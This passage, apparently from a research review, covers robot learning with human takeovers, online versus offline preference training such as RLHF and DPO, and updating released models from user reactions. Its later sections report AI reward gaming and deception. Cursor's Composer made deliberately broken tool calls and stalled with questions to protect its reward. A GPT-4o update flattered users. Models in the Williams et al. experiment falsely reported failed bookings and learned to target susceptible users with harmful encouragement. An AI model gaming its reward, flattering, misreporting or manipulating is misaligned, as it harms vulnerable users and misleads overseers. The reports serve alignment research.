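burden = number of takeovers × (time lost per switch + actions per takeover)

with time measured in actions. By this formula and the numbers in the table, ThriftyDAgger is less work than SafeDAgger if each switch takes as long as about eight actions. It is less work than LazyDAgger only if each switch takes as long as 52 actions, which is half of a typical run.

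In a test on a real surgical robot that threaded a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which is better. Behavior cloning failed every time. When a person could take over, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 15 attempts, with an average of 0.4 takeovers per attempt.

### One person supervising three robots

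When a person decides when to take over from a robot, most of their work is watching it, which a count of takeovers doesn't measure. To measure this work, Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots. With methods in which the robot requests help, participants played a card-matching game until a robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over, they watched all three robots without a game.

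| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Actions by the person | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

Participants reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Hoque and colleagues suspect that people found it hard to watch three robots at once with HG-DAgger and disliked SafeDAgger's frequent interruptions. The second explanation fits Mark and colleagues' email experiment, in which interruptions increased stress without slowing the work.

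Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants spent 179 of the 350 time steps operating a robot. At that rate, one person could keep up with at most about six robots and would have no time for anything else.

### Showing the plan before acting

When a robot hands over control, it discards its plan, even though the plan may have been fine. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025), the robot displays its plan when it is uncertain, and the person can approve the plan or reject it and show the robot what to do. The person can also relabel a wrong plan as a correct example for a different command, for instance when the robot was told to insert the red bolt but planned to pick up the yellow one.

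The approvals and rejections also show how often the robot is wrong at each level of uncertainty. ASkDAgger uses this to meet a target, such as asking before 90% of the actions that would fail. With that target, if the robot would fail on 30% of its actions, 3% of all actions fail without the robot asking first. Once it would fail on only 5%, that drops to 0.5%.

Meeting the target is hard because the robot gets feedback only when it asks, and it asks mostly when it is uncertain, so it gets little feedback on its confident mistakes. ASkDAgger has the robot ask about some actions at random and estimates how often the remaining actions would have failed. In a test on recognizing handwritten digits with a 90% target, the system asked for feedback on 89.9% of the failures, compared with 63% without the estimates.

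On a real robot arm that inserted bolts into a 3D-printed engine, Luijkx and colleagues collected 150 demonstrations and timed each kind of response:

| Response | Person's time | Total time, including the robot's work |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | 3.7 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Show the correct action | 7.0 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Relabel the plan | 7.5 seconds | 8 seconds |

Approving a plan takes the person about half as long as demonstrating, but the whole cycle is only 8% shorter because the robot's movement takes up most of it. Relabeling is quick overall because the robot doesn't have to carry out the relabeled plan. In simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, relabeling raised the robot's average reward by 62%.

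As the robot improved, approvals became most of the new examples, and the robot kept a high success rate throughout by asking for help. But these results come from a single setup, and the simulations used a program as the teacher. Luijkx and colleagues did not measure mental load and call for studies with participants. Such studies could also check whether people still read the plans after approving 50 in a row, as many testers of coding agents apparently did not.

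### Learning from the person's share of the work

All of these methods ask people to do something for the robot's benefit. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, presented at a 2026 conference on human-robot interaction, Candon, Zhang and colleagues also use what people do anyway. In their study, a robot arm passes ingredients to a person assembling a pizza. The person may care about the order of the ingredients and how many are on the table at once.

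The robot assumes that the same preferences apply to both partners. If sauce and cheese are both on the table and the person adds the cheese first, the robot takes this as evidence that it should also pass the cheese first. Suppose it starts with equal 50% beliefs that the person wants cheese first and that they don't care. Suppose also that someone who wants cheese first adds it first 90% of the time, and someone who doesn't care does so half the time. If the person adds cheese first on every pizza, the robot's belief that they want cheese first rises to 64% after one pizza and 85% after three.

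That evidence exists only if the person has a choice. If the robot always passes the cheese before the sauce, the person can use only the cheese at first, and the robot can't learn what they want from the order. The person may also just reach for the nearest container.

People in the study could also press buttons to approve or reject what the robot did. Candon and colleagues compared learning from the button presses, from the person's own work, and from both. They ran 100 simulated sessions of ten pizzas for each setting, then had 21 real people make three pizzas each.

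| Learned from | Error in simulation | Error with real people | Robot actions that conflicted with real people's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| The person's own work | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

The error is the distance between the true and estimated preference weights. In simulation, combining the two sources clearly helped. With real people, the differences in error were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and adding the buttons did not reduce the number of conflicts. One likely reason is that the simulated people gave correct feedback at every step, while real people could skip it or make mistakes.

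The 33% is the most encouraging figure because it required no extra effort from the person. But the researchers calculated these results from recordings after the sessions, and the robot did not adapt while people were cooking. The study shows how much people's actions reveal, but it did not test whether a robot can use that information in time to help them.

### Skills and values

A takeover shows the robot what to do but not why. Suppose someone steers a delivery robot around a rug. The rug may be valuable, the robot's wheels may slip on it, or a dog may be asleep there. If all three reasons make the detour equally likely, the takeover doesn't help the robot infer which one is right. A robot trained with DAgger learns only to match the person's actions, so it might keep avoiding the rug after the dog has left, then fail to avoid the dog in the hallway. A robot that estimated a reward function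 could at least detect its uncertainty about the reason and ask the person.

This matters less when a robot is learning a skill, because the goal is clear. In the ring, cable and bolt experiments, the researchers could check whether the robot had succeeded. The robot had to learn how to do the job, and it didn't matter much why the teacher held the ring at a certain angle. Good results on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that a robot can find out what someone wants.

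ThriftyDAgger's rule for asking for help has the same limitation. The robot that carries the mug too high is in a familiar situation and will almost certainly deliver the mug, so neither novelty nor risk would make it ask. To detect the problem, it would need to estimate the chance that the person objects, which requires a model of the preferences it is trying to learn.

The findings about workload should carry over better. Watching three robots is tiring and frequent interruptions are annoying, whether the robots are learning to thread a ring or how someone likes their kitchen arranged.

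The experiments on pushes, driving and pizza are closer to learning values, but they involved narrow preferences about things like cup height, lanes, speed and the order of ingredients. The researchers had also built the relevant features into the robot beforehand. A preference about privacy would be a harder test. If someone turns a household robot's camera away from a guest, and the robot's features are height, speed and tilt, it may learn only that this person likes the camera to point left.

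## Fresh comparisons against a fixed dataset in RLHF

Online RLHF usually happens before release, with paid annotators or a reward model as the judge, so it is only indirect evidence about whether an assistant should learn about a person during a task. Still, it resembles an assistant learning from a traveler's reaction to its offer, in that the model trains on judgments of its own latest replies.

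"Fresh" can describe the replies or the judgments, and many methods refresh only the replies. According to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), reward models typically learn from a fixed set of comparisons and then supply the feedback during online training.

| Method | Who writes the replies the model trains on | When people judge replies |
|---|---|---|
| Offline preference learning | Usually another model or an earlier version | Before training |
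| RLHF with a fixed reward model | The current model | Before training (the reward model then judges new replies) |
| RLHF with fresh labels | The current model | During training |

In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call training "on-policy" when the current model writes the replies and "off-policy" when they come from elsewhere. Off-policy data can introduce behavior the model would not yet produce, while on-policy data corrects what it actually does.

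### The RLHF objective and the DPO loss

In the last step of RLHF, the policy π maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply from the policy π, r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before this step. The distance in the penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over replies that π writes.

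Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, set out how direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reward model. For any reward function, the policy that maximizes J is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

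Every policy therefore implies a reward function. DPO puts this implied reward into the choice rule from the flight example. The rule depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. If people preferred reply y⁺ to reply y⁻, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ(λ log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − λ log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training lowers the loss by making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy doesn't have to write anything during training, which makes DPO much cheaper than RLHF.

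### Replies that nobody compared

Suppose someone asks for a plan for Saturday in Lisbon, and the model has three possible replies. A is a good plan, B is a duller one, and C sends the traveler to a museum that has closed. The dataset compares only A with B, and annotators preferred A 73% of the time. With λ = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when A is about 2.7 times as likely as B. Both policies below satisfy this:

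| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 49.5% | 72.4% | 7.3% |
| Probability of B | 49.5% | 26.6% | 2.7% |
| Probability of C | 1.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| Average DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| KL from the reference model | 0 | 0.11 | 3.83 |

The loss is the same for both policies because no comparison in the dataset includes C. Training could produce either policy, depending on how changes to the network's shared weights happen to affect C. The RLHF objective differs between them because it measures the KL divergence on the current policy's own outputs, and policy 2's penalty is about 35 times as large as policy 1's.

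Fresh comparisons would also correct policy 2 quickly. If annotators compared 100 pairs of its replies to the same prompt, about 18 pairs would include C with either A or B, and in each of those they could reject C.

Some of DPO's weaknesses come from its loss function rather than from old data. Hu and colleagues consider a reference model that already answers some prompts ideally and others badly. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any loss in DPO's family that improves the bad answers must make the ideal ones worse. A comparison of RLHF with DPO therefore reflects differences in both the data and the loss function.

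### Better classifiers, worse writers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of the data by using one loss function for both kinds of training. It was a close relative of DPO called identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected replies instead of an ever larger one. The experiment worked as follows:

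1. A preference model with 11 billion parameters played the human annotators. It relabeled the comparisons in four public datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations.
2. In offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from these labels.
3. In online training, a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, first learned to predict the labels. The policy then wrote fresh pairs of replies, and this smaller model chose the better one.

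Both policies therefore depended on the same "human" judgments. Online training added only the smaller model's predictions about new replies, so it wasn't obvious that this would help.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally won more often against a fixed opponent than the offline policy did, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings for the offline policy and only one for the online policy, so poor tuning of the offline policy probably doesn't explain the gap. Both kinds of policy eventually got worse with more training because they overfitted to an imperfect stand-in for the 11-billion-parameter judge.

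Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied replies | Save all the online run's data, shuffle it and train offline on it | Little improvement, except on chatbot conversations |
| The fixed replies are of poor quality | Train offline on replies from the finished online policy | Win rate stayed low |
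| Offline policies can't recognize good replies well enough | Compare their accuracy at this with their win rate | Almost no relationship |
| The loss function compares pairs | Train only on the winning reply in each pair | Gap remained, except on chatbot conversations |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with up to 11 billion parameters | Gap shrank slowly |

The first test is the most informative because shuffling changed only when each reply appeared. In its original order, the saved data would have reproduced the online run exactly. A little shuffling did no harm, but a lot did. The replies therefore have to be close to what the policy would currently write, but need not match it exactly.

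Second, and more surprisingly, offline training on the finished online policy's replies barely helped, even though those replies were much better than the starting model's. Offline training worked better when at least one reply in each pair came from the starting model, perhaps because a model learns little from comparing two excellent replies that it would not write itself.

Offline policies learned their immediate task, picking out the preferred reply in the fixed dataset 60–70% of the time. Online policies scored slightly below 50% but wrote better replies. In every run, the dataset's preferred replies became less likely during training, and the drop was steepest offline. An offline policy can lower its loss by making the preferred reply unlikely and the rejected one even less likely. The lost probability has to go to other replies, as it went to C in the Lisbon example.

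These experiments used small models and a simulated judge, and online training took more computation. Tang and colleagues don't conclude that offline methods must do worse. If developers keep replacing the fixed dataset with newer replies, offline training effectively becomes online training.

More recent tests in *CroCo* (2026), which applied DPO to the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B, support the same conclusion. DPO improved the model in 10 of 14 settings when the comparisons used its own replies, but the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero when they used replies from another model, aya-3B. Training aya-3B on its own replies improved it in 11 of 14 settings, so the aya-3B data was not simply bad.

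### When a fixed dataset is enough

Offline learning has a guarantee if the dataset covers everything the policy might do. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, state this condition, called global coverage, for a dataset of replies written by the reference model:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ M for every policy π, prompt x and reply y

M is the largest factor by which any policy could raise the probability of any reply relative to the reference model. In the Lisbon example, M would be 100, because a policy that always sent the traveler to the closed museum would make C 100 times as likely as the reference model does.

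If the condition holds, DPO's shortfall in J is at most proportional to M × √ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implied rewards on the reference model's replies. If the condition fails because the reference model never writes some reply, DPO can do arbitrarily badly, even with almost no error on the replies it has data for.

Global coverage is very hard to satisfy for language. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word replies. The reference model must give at least one of them a probability of 10⁻³⁰ or less, so if training could produce every possible policy, M would be at least 10³⁰.

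RLHF with fresh replies needs much less coverage from the data. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the penalty keeps the final policy within a KL divergence of 2R/λ from the reference model, so the data has to cover only policies that close. With R = 1 and λ = 1, a reward model that wrongly gave C the top score could raise C's probability from 1% to at most about 7%, because the penalty limits the effect of the error without correcting it.

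This theory can be reconciled with Tang and colleagues' first test, in which better coverage didn't close the gap. Their shuffled dataset covered only the replies that the online policy had written, and an offline policy could drift toward other replies. Tang and colleagues suspect that existing theory mispredicted some of their results because it assumes that the data covers every reply.

Offline training can also do well on replies missing from the data if the model generalizes correctly. Song and colleagues construct an example in which DPO makes the best reply more likely even though it appears in none of the comparisons. Similarly, if the data shows that travelers prefer one stop to two, a model that represents flights by their number of stops may rate a direct flight even higher.

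Song and colleagues also tested a compromise called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to fixed comparisons, but the policy also writes fresh, unlabeled replies, which training uses to measure and penalize its KL divergence. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69. Full RLHF had a higher win rate in earlier work, but HyPO's improvement over DPO suggests that part of the benefit of fresh replies requires no new feedback.

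Fresh comparisons can reduce error faster than a fixed dataset because coverage improves during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of DPO in which the current policy writes each new batch of replies. After a large enough batch, the policy is closer to the ideal one, so the next batch contains more of the replies the ideal policy would write. In this analysis, each round reduces the error by a constant factor. With a fixed dataset from the starting model, the worst-case error falls only as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many.

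The proof assumes that annotators follow the standard choice rule exactly and that the ideal policy is among those the training can produce. The required batch size also depends on how poorly the starting model covers the ideal policy, so even the first round could need many comparisons. Careful selection of pairs can partly compensate. Kim and colleagues' method for choosing informative pairs before training needs only two rounds when combined with on-policy data.

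### Ten times fewer labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent gain. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, collecting fresh labels after every batch of 64 prompts. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their best method matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000.

The four methods they compared differ in how they collect replies:

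- **Offline RLHF.** The starting model writes all the replies.
- **Periodic RLHF.** After every 400 batches, developers train a new policy, which writes the next replies.
- **Online RLHF.** Both the reward model and the policy change a little after every batch.
- **Information-directed exploration.** This works like online RLHF, but the system also chooses which replies to compare.

All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and the last did best. Earlier online training algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. They also tried updating the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, but this worked less well.

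The feedback was again simulated, by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgments. The tenfold gain can't be attributed to fresher data alone, because the methods also differed in other ways. For example, offline RLHF updated the policy on random pairs of replies, while online RLHF also used the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 replies.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million fresh labels would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold gain. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tested, so it is much weaker evidence than the tenfold gain.

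### Finding the best reply

Whether fixed data is enough also depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies methods that always maximize J for the current reward estimate. Kang calls them greedy because they get no bonus for trying unfamiliar replies, although the policy still picks replies at random according to their probabilities.

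Earlier work by Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly such a method learns the ideal policy, including the probability of every reply. Kang asks only how quickly the reward model learns to rank the best reply first:

| | Learning the ideal policy | Learning the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret after T rounds of online learning | Grows as log T | Stays below a fixed limit |
| Fixed comparisons needed for an average regret of ε | Proportional to 1/ε | Proportional to log(1/ε) |

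Reducing the average regret from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as many fixed comparisons by the first measure but only about twice as many by the second. A developer who plans to generate several replies and show the user the highest-scoring one may therefore need much less data than the older results suggest. This holds for both offline and online learning.

The result requires that the reward model can learn the true reward function and that the best reply beats every other possible reply by some minimum margin. The second condition is hard to take literally, since changing one comma in the best itinerary barely makes it worse. Kang reads it as applying to replies that differ in ways people would notice.

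The guarantee also covers only replies that the reference model could write. This kind of training changes how likely those replies are but doesn't add new ones. If the best itinerary had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the data, learning to rank it first could still take a very long time.

### An agent trained offline

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where offline training did well at a much lower cost. OffSeeker is an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web in many steps. The usual way to train such an agent is to let it search the live web and reward it for correct answers. Zhou and colleagues spent about $350 on search fees for 50 training steps of this kind, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that training WebExplorer, a similar agent, cost over $2,900 in search fees.

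They trained OffSeeker first on 33,000 recorded examples of successful research and then with DPO on 21,000 pairs. These were the results on six benchmarks:

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker before DPO | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer (trained online) | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

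OffSeeker and WebExplorer each lead on three benchmarks. OffSeeker had most of its ability before DPO, which added 1.0 to 3.9 points. Online training has sometimes added more. It raised the scores of WebSailor-v2, a larger agent, by 6.7 to 15.8 points on the four benchmarks for which Zhou and colleagues list results. But it changed the scores of DeepDive-9B, another small agent, by only −0.6 to +3.0 points on three benchmarks.

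The low cost also depends on what one counts. Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search fees as zero, but agents had to search the web to produce its training examples. The tasks they sampled averaged 11.2 tool calls each. At their price of $1 per 1,000 searches, the 33,000 examples would cost about $370 if every call were a search, not counting discarded attempts. Other developers can, however, reuse the examples without paying again.

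OffSeeker also fits the earlier findings better than its label suggests. After the first stage of training, the agent attempted each question several times, and a language model scored the attempts. Each of the best two was paired with each of the worst two, giving four DPO pairs per question. The comparisons were therefore about the agent's own behavior at the start of DPO, as in the offline datasets that worked best for Tang and colleagues. Because the questions have correct answers, the results provide little evidence about learning what a particular person wants.

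### Looking for better replies on purpose

Fresh comparisons help only if the model sometimes writes the replies that people would like best. Most online RLHF leaves this to chance, an approach researchers call passive exploration. If a good reply has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing, annotators will rarely see it.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove how slow this can be. Even with only two possible replies, there is a reference model for which online DPO has a substantial chance of staying well short of the best policy for

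½ × e^(1/(8λ)) rounds

This is 259 rounds when λ = 0.02 and about 134,000 when λ = 0.01. A developer who wants new behavior would naturally choose a small λ, because it lets the policy move far from the reference model, but passive exploration may not find that behavior.

The usual remedy is optimism, which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes as acting as if the world were better than current estimates suggest, as far as the evidence allows. The model should try an untested reply that might be excellent, because either the reply is good or the annotators' rejection is informative.

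Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the current policy writes one reply and the reference model writes the other. The new term penalizes the policy for giving high probability to the reference model's replies, which pushes the policy toward less familiar replies. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO avoids the exponential delay above. In a preliminary experiment, it matched other versions of DPO with significantly less data.

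Other researchers have put the bonus in the reward model instead. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gives the general form, which favors reward functions under which the best policy would score highly. The bonus is meant to inflate the scores of uncertain replies so that the policy tries them.

Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this bonus has no effect with the standard KL penalty. Intuitively, the reward model can get the bonus by raising every score by the same amount, which changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the policy. With some other penalties, the bonus pushes the policy back toward the reference model's usual replies.

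Li and colleagues propose a bonus that is larger for replies the reference model rarely writes. In their tests, the bonus generally did better than passive exploration, and its best version beat several earlier bonuses. They also show that some earlier heuristic bonuses are special cases of theirs, so those methods may have explored in practice even though the general formula doesn't explain why.

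Asghari and colleagues instead choose more informative comparisons from the replies the model already writes. The model writes 16 replies to each prompt, and 100 small networks predict which reply in each pair people would prefer. Annotators then judge the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a question about whether a text was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

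This method has the best experimental support of the exploration methods here, although only with simulated feedback. It resembles asking the question with the highest information gain, so it may have the same weakness, since the networks could disagree strongly about two replies when the choice between them hardly matters. It also can't find a reply that isn't among the 16.

Bonuses that push the model toward unfamiliar replies have weaker support. Kim and colleagues' theory explains the gains from fresh data without any bonus, and Kang's theory does the same for learning the best reply. A bonus should matter most when the reference model almost never writes the best reply, which may be rare in ordinary chat benchmarks.

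### From annotators to users

Feedback helps more when it concerns the system's own current behavior, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to learning during a task. DAgger uses the same idea in robots. For example, a traveler who rejects an early flight corrects an error the assistant is making now, whereas a questionnaire might never cover early flights.

A group of annotators can supply 20,000 comparisons for RLHF, but a system that learns during a task has to infer one traveler's preferences from a handful of reactions.

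A bad attempt also does much less harm in training than in deployment. An annotator who rejects an itinerary with a closed museum loses a couple of minutes, but a traveler who follows it loses part of a Saturday. Rewarding unusual replies can therefore be sensible in training and harmful in a booking agent. Annotators can also compare two replies to the same request, while a traveler choosing between two flights usually takes only one and never learns what the other would have been like.

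## Updating a released model from its users

Users react to a model's work all day, so its developer can get fresh judgments of it without hiring annotators. In live updating, the developer uses those reactions to change the model's weights, then releases the new version to everyone.

### From a keystroke to a new model

Cursor, a code editor built around AI, has described two such loops. The simpler one trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how it works:

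1. Whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, Tab either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. It handles over 400 million of these requests a day.
2. The person accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignores it and carries on.
3. Cursor turns the reaction into a reward. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.
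4. Training makes high-reward actions more likely, and Cursor sends the new version to users. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so Tab should show it only when p is above 25%. This resembles the rule for asking questions, with 0.25 as the burden of an unwanted interruption. Cursor chose that number, and the users' reactions only tell Tab how large p is.

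The loop has to be fast because of the training method, called policy gradient. It estimates how to change the weights from

∇J = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

where s is the state of the code, a is what Tab does, π is Tab's policy and R is the reward. ∇J is the direction in which changing the weights raises the average reward fastest. The formula holds only for actions that the current version chose, so after each update Cursor needs new reactions to the new version.

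The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and ignored fewer.

A keystroke is still a crude sign of what someone wants. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of the loop, built by the software project RLinf, that records a rejection if the person doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Someone who spends longer than that thinking about a good suggestion therefore counts as disliking it. Acceptance can mislead too. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub first optimized its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how much of the accepted text people keep.

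### A coding agent that changes every five hours

Cursor's second loop trains Composer, an agent that edits whole files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs tests to catch major regressions before the release.

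The signals include what people do with Composer's edits and what they write next. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the training had these effects on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates. But the gains come from people doing their own work, so they are better evidence of usefulness than a simulated user's score.

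Composer also found ways to earn reward without helping anyone. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as bad examples.

In the other exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit lost points but a question did not. Nothing in the reward function discouraged these questions, however many Composer asked. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. A model that asks more clarifying questions is therefore not necessarily doing so to learn what its user wants.

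Jackson and colleagues argue that live training at least exposes such tricks, because real users complain when they don't get what they need, whereas a simulated test records a higher score. Complaints only reveal faults that users notice.

### What real users add

Cursor says its main reason for training on live use is that developers can build a realistic copy of a programmer's computer but not of the programmer. Tang and colleagues found a difference between simulated and real people in their planning experiment, where a simulated operator was far more forthcoming than real people.

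Some things people care about are also hard to test. Cursor says existing benchmarks don't do a good job of measuring how its later Composer 2.5 model communicates or how much effort it puts into a task, though both matter in real use.

Users' needs also change after release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI writes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Annotators who compared answers for the original release could hardly have prepared the model for that. A developer could notice the change and commission new comparisons, but users' reactions arrive sooner and cover uses that nobody at the company has thought of.

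Live updating doesn't solve the problem that people want different things. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations, which would narrow the group each model has to serve.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented failure of training on user ratings happened in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. On Sunday, OpenAI responded to this behavior by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

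This was the latest of several periodic updates since GPT-4o's release a year earlier, a much slower cycle than Cursor's. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

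Each change had looked beneficial by itself. As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.30 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance toward flattery by 0.12. The candid reply is still ahead by 0.18 after any one change and by 0.06 after any two, but with all three, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.06.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it based on their reaction.

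That A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just taught the model to earn better ratings. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model does well in both training and the test.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because the company calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report a test without the ratings. OpenAI does say that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. It has since committed to letting concerns about behavior block a release even when the A/B results are good, and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

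### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on simulated ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on those labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of replies to compare.

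| Situation | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chat | Support for what the user already wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had gone through |
| Advice about a risky first step, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
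| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The booking case is particularly relevant to the trip assistant. The user couldn't see that the tool call had failed, so they gave the lie a thumbs-up before its consequences appeared. Cursor's argument that real users expose a cheating model holds only if users discover the cheating before they give feedback.

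In those runs, every user could be won over by harmful behavior. The researchers then changed the therapy chats so that most users gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users and give it to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A model can gain by targeting susceptible users even if they make up only 2% of all users. Suppose harmful encouragement gains 1 point with a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. Encouraging everyone averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points per user, while encouraging only the susceptible users averages 0.02. The model would lose that gain if it mistook more than about 2% of the other users for susceptible ones, so it needs a reliable cue. In the experiment, the susceptible users' background descriptions provided one by implying that these users were gullible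 or overly dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the result also holds when the descriptions don't mention gullibility.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to see in averages. If 2% of therapy chats are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 random therapy chats has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. If only one conversation in 100 is a therapy chat, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations from the whole product has a 98% chance of seeing no harmful therapy chats.

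Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

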